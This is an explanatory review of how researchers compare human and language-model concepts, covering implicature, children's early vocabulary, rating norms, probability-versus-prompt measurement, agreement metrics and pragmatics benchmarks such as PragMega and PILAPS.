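# Comparing human and language-model concepts through pragmatics and word learning

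## Concepts, implied meaning and children's first words

Language models produce text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. They use words like "dog", "promise" and "peace" fluently, and cognitive scientists and AI researchers want to know whether those words reflect the same concepts in models as in people. Researchers usually give people and models the same task and study where their answers differ. Some tasks involve working out what a speaker implies, while others involve learning or judging words, especially those children learn first.

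### What a concept is

A concept is whatever a person or a model uses to group things and draw inferences about them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Concepts* uses birds as an example. Someone who recognises an animal as a bird can use what they already know about birds to infer that it may well fly off. If they learn that birds have feathers, they can store that fact so that it applies to all other birds.

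Philosophers disagree about what concepts are, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) sets out three main positions. The default view in cognitive science is that concepts are mental representations, symbols of some kind in the thinker's head that combine into whole thoughts. Other theorists think concepts are abilities, so having the concept of a cat is being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. A third group holds that concepts are abstract objects, roughly the meanings of words, which many people can grasp.

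The dispute matters in practice when the thinker is a machine. If a concept is an ability, then a model that sorts and reasons about cats just as people do has the concept of a cat, and there is nothing further to find out (unless one denies that a program can have such abilities). If a concept is a representation, the same performance doesn't establish what produced it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives the example of a chess computer that it can make good sense to describe as wanting its queen out early, although a programmer who read the code would find nothing with that content.

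Researchers can't observe a concept directly, so they have to infer it from evidence such as behaviour. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine described the classic difficulty with doing this, which Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) apply to AI in *Concept Alignment*. In Quine's example, a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit in the grass. The word may mean "rabbit", but it may also mean a still-attached part of a rabbit or a momentary stage in a rabbit's life. Quine argued that any behaviour the linguist goes on to observe will fit all of these meanings.

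Rane and colleagues mention a more ordinary case of this problem from machine learning, in which an image classifier had learned to attach the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf photographs. The classifier and a person would both label a wolf in snow "wolf", but they would disagree about a wolf on grass or a husky in snow. Agreement on any behavioural test of concepts is therefore informative only if the test includes cases where rival concepts would lead to different answers.

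People can also have different concepts even when they use the same words. If a young child watches someone pour the same amount of juice into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one, the child will still think the taller glass contains more. The child lacks the adult's concept of volume, and would have trouble agreeing with an adult on how to divide the juice fairly.

Researchers can also study concepts through internal activity, using brain imaging for people and vectors for neural networks. Vectors are the lists of numbers that a network computes for each word or image. A researcher might check, for instance, whether the step from "man" to "king" runs parallel to the step from "woman" to "queen". Rane and colleagues regard such a match as a clue, but warn that it does not guarantee that the model uses the concepts as a person would. They think concept alignment, in which a person and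 an AI system use sufficiently similar concepts to understand a situation, has to come before any attempt to give such systems human values.

### How a language model learns

To train a language model, developers first split a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of this text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that did come next. It repeats this step an enormous number of times. Developers usually train chat models further on instructions and on human judgements of the models' answers.

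The probabilities yield a measure that researchers use a good deal. The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it in its context:

surprisal(word) = −log P(word | context)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with probability 1/1000 has a surprisal of about 10 bits. After "The dog began to", the word "bark" has low surprisal and "evaporate" has high surprisal. Training lowers the average surprisal of the tokens in the training text, so psychologists who use surprisal to study a model are using the quantity it was trained to minimize.

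A child can hear "dog" while a dog licks her hand, but this procedure gives the model the word only alongside other words. The model lacks what researchers call grounding, the connection of words to perception and action. Rane and colleagues use apples to explain why grounding might matter. One person may think of a red, sweet apple and another of a green, tart one, but both have handled and eaten apples among other people who did the same, so each can safely trust that the other knows what "apple" means.

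A vision-language model learns from images as well as text, which gives it some grounding. In Imagen, an early image generator, the developers took a model trained on text, left it unchanged, and trained the rest of the system to match visual information to that model's representations of words. Rane and colleagues, who describe this process, call such systems a first step towards human-like grounding. The grounding is limited, since a model that has processed a million pictures of peaches has never held or tasted one. Many commercial models now learn from images too, so anyone drawing conclusions about learning from text alone has to check what the model was trained on.

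### What speakers mean beyond what they say

Pragmatics concerns how listeners get from the literal meaning of an utterance to what the speaker meant. The philosopher H. P. Grice gives an example in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). A man standing beside his stranded car tells a passer-by that he is out of petrol, and she replies that there is a garage round the corner. She hasn't said that the garage is open or that it has petrol to sell, but he will take her to think that it is open, or at least may be. Grice calls this kind of meaning, which a speaker conveys without stating it, an implicature.

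Grice's explanation rests on listeners assuming that the speaker is cooperating, that is, contributing what the conversation needs at that point. He spells out what this involves in maxims under four headings. Under Quantity, the speaker should give as much information as the exchange needs and no more. Under Quality, she should say only what she believes to be true and has adequate evidence for. Relation has a single maxim, to be relevant. Under Manner, she should be clear, brief and orderly and avoid ambiguity. Grice doubted whether the warning against too much information was needed, and admitted that "be relevant" leaves open questions he found very hard, such as what kinds of relevance there are and how they shift as a conversation goes on.

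The driver can reason as follows: "She has told me about a garage, and I have no reason to think she isn't cooperating. Her remark would be irrelevant unless she thought I might get petrol there. She knows I can work this out and has done nothing to stop me, so she means that I might get petrol there." Listeners need not go through these steps consciously, but Grice insists that such an argument must be available for the implicature to count as conversational.

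Speakers often break a maxim so openly that the listener has to look for a reason. Grice imagines a teacher writing a reference for a student who is applying for a philosophy job. The teacher writes only that the student's English is excellent and his attendance is regular. The teacher obviously knows more and knows that the reader wants more, so the reader concludes that the student is no good at philosophy.

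Grice treats irony and metaphor as open breaches of his maxim of Quality. In his example of irony, a man whose friend has just betrayed him to a business rival remarks that the friend is "a fine friend", and his audience, who know the story, understand roughly the opposite. His example of metaphor is "You are the cream in my coffee", which cannot be literally true of a person, so the listener looks for some respect in which the person resembles cream. Speakers also imply meaning through indirect requests, which get someone to do something without openly asking for it. In an example from *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022), a woman points at a full bag of garbage and asks her husband, "Are you going out?" She wants him to take the bag with him.

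Several features of implicatures make it harder to write test questions about them. A speaker can usually cancel an implicature, as the passer-by would if she added that the garage is probably shut. What the speaker says may also be true while the implicature is false. Finally, an implicature can be indeterminate. In another of Grice's examples, a man reports that a friend is doing well at his new job in a bank and hasn't been to prison yet. He may mean that the friend is easily tempted or that the friend's colleagues are treacherous, and Grice allows that the list of possible readings may be endless. An experimenter who marks one reading as correct is therefore choosing the one most people are likely to reach. Hu and colleagues concede this about their own answer key, and note that individuals vary widely in how they use and understand non-literal language.

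Pragmatics is a good place to look for shared concepts because a listener has to use them to reason about another mind. To follow the remark about the garage, the driver needs to know what garages are for and have some idea of what the passer-by knows and what she thinks he wants. A correct answer from a model doesn't prove that it represents any of this. As Hu and colleagues point out, texts rarely explain what an indirect request was meant to achieve, but a story in which someone complains of the cold may well continue with someone else closing the window. A model could learn the connection between remark and outcome from many such stories. Hu and colleagues are interested in language models partly because they have no explicit, symbolic representations of mental states, so their successes may show how much a listener could understand without them.

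### How researchers measure children's vocabulary

The other test starts from the beginning of language learning. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, infants' eye movements first show signs of word recognition at about 6 months, and children usually say their first words around their first birthday. These words are similar across children. Braginsky, Yurovsky and colleagues (2019), in *Consistency and Variability in Children's Word Learning Across Languages*, list words for important people ("mom", "dad"), social routines ("hi", "uh-oh"), animals ("dog", "duck") and foods ("milk", "banana").

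Most of the evidence about children's first words comes from parents. On the MacArthur-Bates Communicative Development Inventory, the standard vocabulary checklist, a parent marks which of some 400 to 700 words the child understands, or understands and says. For older children, the parent marks only the words the child says. The method is cheap and covers far more words than a laboratory session could. Parents choose from a printed list and report what the child does now, so they don't have to rely on memory.

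Frank, Braginsky and colleagues (2016) describe several weaknesses of the parent checklist in *Wordbank*. Some parents overestimate what their children know, and others underestimate it. Parents of young children are probably better at judging whether a child understands "ball" than whether she understands "of". The list also misses many of the words that an older child knows. A single mark on it is not good evidence that a particular child knows a particular word.

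Averages over large numbers of children are much steadier, so Frank and colleagues built Wordbank, an open archive where researchers pool their checklist data. In 2016 it held data for 14 languages. Hagihara and Miyazawa (2026), in *How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?*, report that it covers more than 40, with several hundred words or more in each. The checklists are adaptations, not translations, so comparisons between languages need care.

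From these data researchers calculate a word's age of acquisition, the age at which half of children are estimated to produce it. For each month of age they take the share of children who say the word, and then fit an S-shaped logistic curve to the points:

share of children at age t = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

The numbers a and b determine the position and steepness of the curve, which crosses one half at t = −a/b. If the fitted curve for "jump" is at 30% at 18 months and 70% at 22 months, the age of acquisition is 20 months. This age describes a population, and any given child may say the word much earlier or later.

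Researchers also sort the words by type. Content words are the nouns, verbs and adjectives that name things, actions and qualities. Function words, such as "of", "because" and "the", mainly serve a grammatical role. Checklist studies usually split the content words into nouns and predicates (verbs, adjectives and the like), and put names for people, social routines and sound effects such as "moo" in a leftover group.

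Hagihara and Miyazawa argue for comparing models with people on early words because many of these words depend more on physical and social knowledge than on knowledge of language. A learner without a body is therefore most likely to differ from people on these words. They contrast "peach", which a child can touch, smell and taste, with "peace", which a child has to learn through verbal explanation or social life. Consistent with this, Coffey, Zeitlin and colleagues (2024) found in *It's All in the Interaction* that the words children learn early are both frequent in what they hear and easy to picture. A model that learns from text also gets word frequencies, though from very different material, but it has no images to connect to the words.

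The expectation could still be wrong. People write constantly about what they see, touch and eat, and Hagihara and Miyazawa cite the view that the patterns of words in text therefore carry considerable knowledge about the world. If so, a model might judge "peach" much as people do without any sensory experience of peaches. On either view, function words would probably give a text-trained model the least trouble. A word like "because" refers to nothing that can be seen or touched, and children also have to learn it largely from the sentences in which it occurs.

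## Collecting comparable answers and measuring agreement

A model's ratings of "peach" may differ from people's because its concept of a peach differs, or because the researcher asked the question differently. For example, people may have rated one word at a time while the model received several hundred in a single list. Researchers settle most of these details before they collect any answers, and their choices can change a model's score substantially.

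### Choosing and instructing the people

Comparisons of word concepts usually reuse human norms, which are published average ratings of words by human participants on attributes such as concreteness. *Contextual assembly of lexical functions in large language models* (Kello, Bruna and Thao, 2025) tested four models against norms in which between 17 and 70 people had rated each word. Tests of pragmatics sometimes use far fewer raters. *PUB* (2024), a pragmatics benchmark, used three evaluators per task, each of whom judged 100 examples. All were fluent English speakers with degrees from a technical university. One careless evaluator would supply a third of the human baseline, so it is a weak basis for saying that a model does better or worse than people.

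Trott (2024), in *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?*, warns that the participants behind English psycholinguistic norms may not represent English speakers in general, and that the text models learn from also comes from a biased subset of speakers. If both overrepresent the same group, a model may agree with the norms and still disagree with many English speakers.

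People and models should get instructions that are as similar as possible. Hagihara and Miyazawa kept the wording of the original rating studies but removed phrases such as "click the button". They also let the models mark a word as unfamiliar, since people could often skip words they didn't know.

The surrounding words are harder to match. People in norming studies see 100 to 150 words in a session, one at a time, and earlier words can influence how they use the scale. Trott gave GPT-4 each item separately, Kello and colleagues used shuffled lists of 78 words, and Hagihara and Miyazawa put all 695 words into one prompt.

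### How closely people agree with each other

No model can match everyone when people disagree about a word, so researchers measure how well people agree with each other before they judge a model. A common method is to correlate each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's and average those correlations. Trott found that GPT-4 matched the human average at least as well as the typical participant did in all but one of the comparisons where this baseline was available. For judgements of how related two uses of a word are, GPT-4's correlation was 0.82 and the typical participant's was 0.79.

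This doesn't mean that GPT-4 understands the words better than people do. Suppose ten people rate a set of words, and each rating combines a judgement that everyone shares with a personal deviation that varies just as much from word to word. One person's ratings will correlate at about 0.67 with the average of the other nine. A model that reproduced only the shared judgement would correlate at about 0.95 with the average of all ten, because averaging cancels out most of the deviations. With three raters instead of ten, the model's correlation would be about 0.87.

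The typical participant's score is therefore a useful reference point, but a model can exceed it. The real ceiling is set by the reliability of the human average, which improves with more raters. (Researchers can also correct a correlation for noise in the ratings.)

Low agreement can also indicate an unclear question. Kello and colleagues found the weakest matches between models and people for arousal, dominance and humour, and matches tended to be weaker for attributes where people's ratings were more spread out. The instructions for dominance, for example, did not specify who or what was supposed to be dominant. A poor match on such an attribute provides little evidence about the model's concepts.

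Likewise, if 85% of people choose the answer marked correct on a multiple-choice question, a model that always chooses it scores higher than people but doesn't answer as they do.

### Reading probabilities or asking a question

In one story, a woman with a full garbage bag asks her husband, "Are you going out?" A researcher can give a model the story, ask what she means, and measure the probability the model assigns to each possible answer as a continuation. The researcher can also label the answers A and B and ask for a letter, or let the model reply in its own words and have someone judge the reply.

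In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared measuring a model's word probabilities directly with asking it questions about language. For example, to test whether a model has learned English verb agreement, one can compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", or quote that phrase in a prompt and ask which word is likely to come next. Across six models, the direct probabilities nearly always gave better scores. The two methods also agreed less as the task and the wording moved further from next-word prediction.

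According to Hu and Levy, a question tests both whether the model has learned the pattern and whether it can report on it. A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that the pattern is missing. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) describes one such case. An earlier study had asked Llama-2-70B for yes-or-no answers about short statements, and the model had done poorly, but its probabilities favoured the correct answer on every item.

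Larger models have made the choice less clear. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Probabilities gave better scores for models with fewer than 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and questions gave better scores for models of that size or more. Most models did well by both methods, but the methods often disagreed about particular sentences. Song and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement one would expect by chance:

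kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The kappa between the two methods was around 0.25. If a model got 90% of the pairs right under each method, the methods would agree on 82% of pairs by chance, with the model right under both on 81% and wrong under both on 1%. A kappa of 0.25 would raise this agreement only to about 86.5%. Two methods can therefore give a model the same high score while identifying different sentences as its mistakes. This matters when comparing the model's mistakes with people's.

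The newest comparison, *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026), tested 17 models on the placement of stress. If Mary gave her teacher and a friend one book each, and gave nothing else to anyone, "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true and "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false. Probabilities gave better results than chance in every model, and better results than questions in the smaller ones. But the best result, 95.3%, came from asking the largest Gemma 4 model to choose between the two sentences. Asking for a yes or no on one sentence at a time generally worked worst.

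Pasternak suggests that models seldom write capitals or bold type for emphasis unprompted, so the probabilities of both sentences are low for reasons unrelated to meaning. To test this, Pasternak marked the stress with random strings of punctuation, which a model would be even less likely to write. Scores fell, but less for forced choice than for probabilities, and forced choice now did significantly better in 12 cases, compared with 5 before. The results fit the explanation but cover only one feature of language.

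Probabilities are also hard to interpret when the sentences being compared share few words. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) looked at general statements such as "Mosquitoes carry malaria". The probability of each statement's ending matched people's ratings less well than the models' own answers did, probably because probability also reflects how common and long the words are. Training for chat can make probabilities a worse measure. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) found that models trained to follow instructions scored consistently lower on grammar tests using raw probabilities than the versions without that training.

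### Turning probabilities and text into answers

When the answers are whole sentences, the researcher has to combine each answer's token probabilities into one score. Suppose one answer has four tokens with a probability of 0.5 each and another has eight with a probability of 0.6 each. The first answer is more probable as a whole, at about 0.063 against 0.017, but the second has the higher average probability per token. The researcher can also correct for how probable each answer would be without the story.

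In *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust*, Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared such scores with answer labels, free text, ratings and a measure of text similarity, using the pragmatics questions of Hu and colleagues. Labels worked best for three of the four models and free text for the fourth. For one model, the best method differed across phenomena such as irony and metaphor. A researcher who picks the method after seeing the results could easily make a model look better or worse than it is, so Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest registering the analysis in advance.

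A common shortcut is to give the model labelled options and treat the most probable letter for the first token of its reply as its answer. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared these letters with the written answers of six chat models. On survey questions about public issues, the two differed in up to 66% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model. Some replies began with a word like "Sure", and others were refusals. On a standard knowledge test, the same model scored 41.0% by its written answers and 34.9% by its first tokens. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found that written answers generally scored higher.

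Written answers need careful scoring too. Wang and colleagues found that simple text matching correctly identified which option a reply meant only 55% of the time, while a classifier they trained on hand-labelled replies was right 99% of the time.

The answer format can change which model scores higher. In *Pragmatic Competence Evaluation of Large Language Models for the Korean Language* (2024), the open model LDCC-Solar beat GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions about implicatures but did worse when both models wrote their own answers.

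In most pragmatics experiments, people read the options and pick one, so a forced choice is usually the closest match to the human task for a large chat model. The probabilities a model assigns are a useful second measure, especially for small models and for sentences that differ by only a word or two, but commercial providers often restrict access to them. Pasternak compares measuring probabilities to testing how a person speaks, and asking questions to testing what a person understands. If that comparison is right, a complete study would need both.

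### Prompt wording, option order and other settings

Small changes to a prompt can change the answers. In one format that Wang and colleagues tested, the instructions included a dummy example ending in "Answer: C", and the largest Llama 2 model's most probable first letter was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under a plain instruction to start with a letter. Trott notes that nobody knows in advance how a particular change will shift a model's answers, and treats the original human instructions as a neutral starting point. Running several wordings and reporting all the results shows how much the answers depend on the wording.

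Option order can hide what a model has learned. Suppose a model gives the letter A a probability of 0.9 when A is the correct answer, and 0.7 when the options are swapped and B is correct. Scored separately, the first order is right and the second is wrong, even though the model gives A less probability when A is wrong. Pasternak's scoring rule combines the two orders by multiplying the probabilities for each answer. The product is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 for the correct answer and 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 for the wrong one, so the item counts as correct.

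*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Cho, 2026) shows what can go wrong without this step. Cho tested whether small models infer "The movie is not excellent" from "The movie is good". People draw such inferences readily for some pairs of words and much less often for others. Several Qwen2 models, given two numbered options, chose the inference almost every time, whichever words were involved. In the procedure Cho describes, the inference is always option 1, so a model that merely favoured "1" would get the same near-perfect score.

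*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that models tend to choose popular wrong answers, whether the researcher scores a single letter or the full text. Changing the scoring method won't remove this bias, so the test writer should make sure no wrong answer is better known than the right one.

Models can also give a different answer each time. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and at zero it nearly always takes the most probable one. Kello and colleagues collected ten ratings of every word at the usual setting of 1, shuffling the words each time. When they repeated the experiment at zero, the ratings of a given word varied only 18% to 25% less for the GPT models and 4% less for Gemini. Most of the variation evidently came from the other words in the list, so repeating an identical prompt would have missed it.

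Many current chat models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can often switch this off. Researchers should treat the two settings as separate conditions, because reasoning can change the answer. In the Korean study, it made pragmatic errors more common. Reasoning also makes first-token probabilities useless, because the answer comes only after the reasoning.

### Test items in the training data

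Human norms and pragmatics tests are often public, so a model may have learned the answers during training. If it rates words by recalling participants' ratings, which is not how the participants rated them, its answers give no evidence about its concepts.

Kello and colleagues looked for signs of this by inviting the models to give decimal ratings. The published averages run to several decimal places, but the models mostly replied with whole or half numbers, and only the average of ten replies came close to the human figure. They add that recall wouldn't explain why models matched people less well on ambiguous attributes. These results count against word-for-word recall, but they can't rule out that a model picked up something looser from the norms, such as which words tend to come near the top.

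Material that appeared after training gives stronger evidence. Trott included ratings of iconicity (how much a word's form resembles its meaning) that came out after GPT-4's training, and GPT-4's ratings still correlated with them at 0.59. For pragmatics, the safest course is to write new stories and collect new answers from people.

### Accuracy and types of error

Accuracy is the share of questions on which a participant chooses the answer marked correct. It is easy to understand, but it treats all wrong answers alike. Suppose people and a model both get 16 of 20 questions about irony right, so both have an accuracy of 80%. The people's four mistakes could all come from taking the remark literally, while the model's four could be answers that have nothing to do with the story.

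An error-type comparison therefore counts how often each group picks each kind of wrong answer. It can also check whether the same questions are hard for both groups. In the puzzle-statement study, people and the two weakest models, Bard and Gemini, all had trouble with statements about actions that might be mutual, such as hugging. This kind of comparison needs enough mistakes to analyze, and a model that gets 19 of 20 questions right makes only one.

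### Rank correlation and Jensen–Shannon divergence

Ratings have no correct answers, so researchers use other measures. A rank correlation tests whether two sets of ratings put the words in the same order. One replaces each rating with its rank and takes the difference d between the two ranks of every word. With n words and no ties, Spearman's coefficient is:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

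Spearman's rank correlation runs from −1, for exactly opposite orders, to 1, for the same order. Ratings often tie when a model replies in whole numbers. Tied words are each given the average of the ranks they span, and an ordinary correlation is then computed on the ranks.

Suppose people rate five words 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a model rates the same words 4.0, 4.1, 4.2, 4.3 and 4.4. The two sets of ratings put the words in the same order, so every rank difference d is 0 and the rank correlation is 1, even though the people used the whole scale and the model's ratings span only 0.4 points.

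Jensen–Shannon divergence picks up this difference by comparing how the two sets of ratings spread over the scale. Call the two distributions P and Q, and let M be their average. For each scale point i:

M(i) = (P(i) + Q(i)) / 2

JSD(P, Q) = ½ × Σ P(i) log₂(P(i) / M(i)) + ½ × Σ Q(i) log₂(Q(i) / M(i))

Terms with a share of zero count as zero. With base-2 logarithms the result lies between 0, for identical distributions, and 1, for distributions with no overlap. To apply it to the example, one first rounds each rating to the nearest whole number and works out the share of words at each point:

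| Rating | People (P) | Model (Q) | Average (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |

For the people, each of the four points other than 4 contributes 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.1) = 0.2, or 0.8 in total. The point at 4 contributes 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.6), or about −0.317, which brings the sum to about 0.483. For the model, only the point at 4 contributes, adding 1 × log₂(1/0.6), or about 0.737. The average of 0.483 and 0.737 is about 0.61.

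The result depends on the bins. With bins a tenth of a point wide, the two sets of ratings would overlap only at 4.0, and the divergence would rise to 0.8. Some software returns the square root of the divergence or uses natural logarithms, so a report should state the formula as well as the bins.

Divergence is also limited, because it doesn't depend on which word received which rating. If the model had rated the five words 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the divergence would be 0 and the rank correlation −1. Researchers therefore need both measures. When Hagihara and Miyazawa asked GPT-4o-mini how easily an adult can physically interact with the things that words name, its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.83 with people's but a divergence of 0.39. The model ordered the words much as people did but used the scale differently. That difference matters to someone selecting all words rated above 4, but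 not to someone choosing the most concrete words in a list, who needs only the order.

### Matching an average and matching a population

Both measures usually start from each word's average rating, which can conceal disagreement. If half of a group rate a word 1 and the other half rate it 5, the average is 3. A model that answers 3 every time matches that average, though nobody in the group gave that answer. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the group's individual ratings and the model's is 1, the maximum.

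Ten replies from one model also can't stand in for ten people's replies. People differ in their experiences with a word and in how they read the scale, whereas the model's replies differ only through chance and changes in the prompt. Hagihara and Miyazawa found that ten ratings of a word from a model varied less than people's ratings did. Trott suggests that a model's answer may sometimes resemble the average guess of a crowd, because the model learns from the writing of many people.

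A higher temperature would make a model's ratings vary more, but not necessarily on the words where people disagree. Kello and colleagues checked whether models' ratings varied most on the words where people disagreed most. The correlations ranged from about 0 to 0.5 across models and attributes, well below those for average ratings.

Hagihara and Miyazawa gave their models a single role, with the instruction "You are a native English speaker", and think this may have narrowed the range of answers. They propose assigning roles that differ in age, gender or background, or asking a model to estimate the whole distribution of people's ratings. Researchers who try either method will need to compare the results with individual human ratings, because a model could produce a realistic amount of disagreement overall but not about the words people disagree on.

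## Testing implied meaning with multiple-choice questions

Most tests that compare how people and models understand implied meaning are multiple-choice. Each question consists of a short story that ends with a remark, called the target utterance, and several possible interpretations of it. The researcher writes each wrong interpretation to represent a particular misunderstanding, so the wrong answers show what kinds of mistakes people and models make as well as how often they make them.

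### How to build a question

Suppose Priya spends an afternoon putting together a bookshelf. When she stands it up, two of the shelves fall out. Her flatmate Tom looks at it and says, "You should do this for a living." What does Tom mean?

| Option | Label | Interpretation it represents |
|---|---|---|
| A. Priya has done a bad job. | Correct | Irony, given the fallen shelves |
| B. Priya could earn her living by building furniture. | Literal | The remark at face value |
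| C. Tom wants Priya to build him a bookshelf. | Wrong non-literal | A hidden meaning, but not the one Tom had in mind |
| D. The bookshelf belongs in the living room. | Associative | A link to the word "living" |
| E. Tom's bus was late. | Unrelated | No connection to the story or the remark |

The labels describe the options, not the reasons for choosing them. Someone who picks B may have missed the irony or read the story carelessly.

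A good test would also include a version in which the shelves stay in place. Tom's remark is then probably sincere, and B becomes the correct answer. A model that had only learned to prefer unflattering interpretations would get the first version right and the second wrong.

A high share of one kind of error, such as literal answers, is informative only if it exceeds the share that random choice would produce, which depends on how many of the wrong options are of that kind. In the example, a quarter of random errors would be literal. Some published questions about metaphor have two literal options among four wrong ones, so half of random errors would be literal.

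### Seven kinds of implied meaning

The models that Hu and colleagues tested are long out of date, but later studies have reused their questions and methods. The questions come from PragMega, a set that the psychologist Sammy Floyd and colleagues wrote and gave to 374 people. It has 20 to 40 English questions on each of seven phenomena:

- **Deceits.** A boy switches off the television and picks up a textbook shortly before his mother comes in, then tells her he has been reading.
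- **Indirect speech.** The wife's question about the full garbage bag comes from this set.
- **Irony.** A father whose children are fighting in the back of the car remarks on how pleasant it is.
- **Maxims.** A woman whose friend asks about the man she was with last night praises the café's latte.
- **Metaphor.** A man describes investors as squirrels collecting nuts.
- **Humour.** The participant picks the best punchline for a joke.
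- **Coherence.** The participant decides whether two sentences form a sensible story.

Hu and colleagues gave seven models almost the same instructions they gave the human participants. The models ranged from GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, to OpenAI's text-davinci-002, whose size is undisclosed. The researchers counted the option number that a model rated most probable as its answer, and they presented each question with its options in five different orders.

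The three smallest models did no better than chance. The three best, text-davinci-002, Flan-T5 XL and the larger of two Tk-Instruct models, beat chance on every task, except for Tk-Instruct on maxims. On some tasks they did nearly as well as people. They did worst on humour, irony and maxims, which Hu and colleagues link to speakers breaking the listener's expectations in these questions. Size didn't fully explain the differences between models, since Flan-T5 XL beat a Tk-Instruct model of the same size.

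People mostly chose the correct answer, sometimes the literal one and rarely any other. The model text-davinci-002 followed the same pattern but chose the literal answer somewhat more often. On humour, it picked the right punchline only 55% of the time, and it chose wrong endings that were slapstick much more often than wrong endings that weren't funny at all. In one joke, a woman buying a whole pie asks for it in four pieces instead of eight because she is on a diet. In the slapstick ending, the shop attendant squirts cream in her face.

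Hu and colleagues also tested whether the stories were necessary by giving 30 new people and the three best models only the remark and the question. Both groups lost the most accuracy on irony, followed by deceits and maxims. They lost less on indirect speech and metaphor, probably because a remark such as "I am getting cold" is a familiar way of making a request in any situation. A question that people can answer without the story tests knowledge of common expressions more than reasoning about a particular speaker.

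In another check, the researchers shuffled either the sentences or all the words of each story, but left the question and answer options intact. The models still did reasonably well on most tasks, with metaphor the main exception. This suggests that they could often find the answer from individual words, such as "vase", "breaks" and "mother" in a story about a boy who blames the dog for an accident. Hu and colleagues expected people to do worse on the shuffled stories but didn't test this. People might also guess many of the answers from shuffled words and clear options, so the result is not yet evidence of a difference between people and models.

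Finally, they compared people and models on individual questions. For indirect speech, irony, maxims and metaphor, the better models tended to give the correct answer a higher probability on questions that more people got right. This may be because people and models use some of the same clues, or because some stories give away the answer, for example by mentioning that a character is angry.

### Yes-or-no answers and the effect of fine-tuning

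Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, used a simpler test. In one example, Esther asks Juan whether he can come to her party on Friday, and he replies that he has to work. They completed the exchange with "which means no" or "which means yes" and checked which version the model found more probable. They used the written answers of ChatGPT and GPT-4 instead, because they couldn't obtain those models' probabilities.

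They tested 600 such exchanges with six prompts. Twenty people each answered a quarter of the questions, so every question had five human answers. The average person chose the intended answer 86.2% of the time, and the best person 92%. Some disagreements with the answer key came from exchanges with more than one reasonable reading, and others from mistakes in the key.

The main comparison concerned fine-tuning, the further training developers give a model after it has learned to predict text. Some developers wrote one instruction for a whole dataset, such as a request to summarise every article. Others used a new instruction for each example, which made the training data more varied.

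| Training | Model | Accuracy with no examples | Accuracy with five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction only | GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 57.7% | 68.7% |
| Dialogue | BlenderBot | 53.4% | 53.3% |
| One instruction per dataset | Flan-T5 (11 billion parameters) | 60.8% | 61.7% |
| A new instruction for each example | Cohere-command | 60.2% | 75.4% |
| A new instruction for each example | text-davinci-001 | 72.3% | 74.5% |
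| A new instruction for each example | GPT-4 | 81.8% | 82.0% |

Guessing would give 50%. Ruis and colleagues conclude that training with a new instruction for each example works best, and the table broadly supports this. But OpenAI had not published exactly how it trained these models or how large they were, so other differences may have contributed. The prompt can also affect scores, since adding a single worked example raised Cohere-command's accuracy from 60.2% to 72.8%. One example can hardly teach a model what people mean by indirect answers, so it probably showed the model what the task was.

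When Ruis and colleagues asked GPT-4 to reason step by step before it answered, it reached the human average.

Flan-T5 did well on PragMega but only slightly better than chance on the yes-or-no questions here, even though Ruis and colleagues used a larger version. A good score on one test of implied meaning is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well on another. Yes-or-no questions also can't show how a model misunderstood a remark, because each has only one wrong answer.

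### From written scenarios to television dialogue

The newest large comparison is by Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, a benchmark of 1,886 questions, half in English and half in Mandarin Chinese. It has three parts, with the same number of questions in each language:

- 165 short written scenarios from PragMega, covering all seven of its phenomena.
- 718 yes-or-no exchanges from the collection that Ruis and colleagues used.
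- 60 questions about longer television dialogue, divided equally between humour, irony and maxims.

For the first two parts, the researchers adapted the English questions to Chinese culture, changing names and idioms that would have sounded odd or been unclear if translated literally. Language models drafted the translations, and human annotators checked and revised them. The researchers dropped five jokes whose puns wouldn't work in Chinese.

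The English television dialogue comes from *The Big Bang Theory* and the Chinese dialogue from the comedy *My Own Swordsman*. The researchers shortened the scenes and changed the characters' names to make the dialogue harder to recognise, but otherwise kept the original lines. They wrote the answer options themselves, except for the correct punchlines, which come from the scripts. In one English question, a man tells a friend who has just broken up with his girlfriend to look on the bright side, and the friend asks what the bright side is. The correct answer is that Comic-Con is only nine months away, and one of the wrong answers is that he will find someone better soon.

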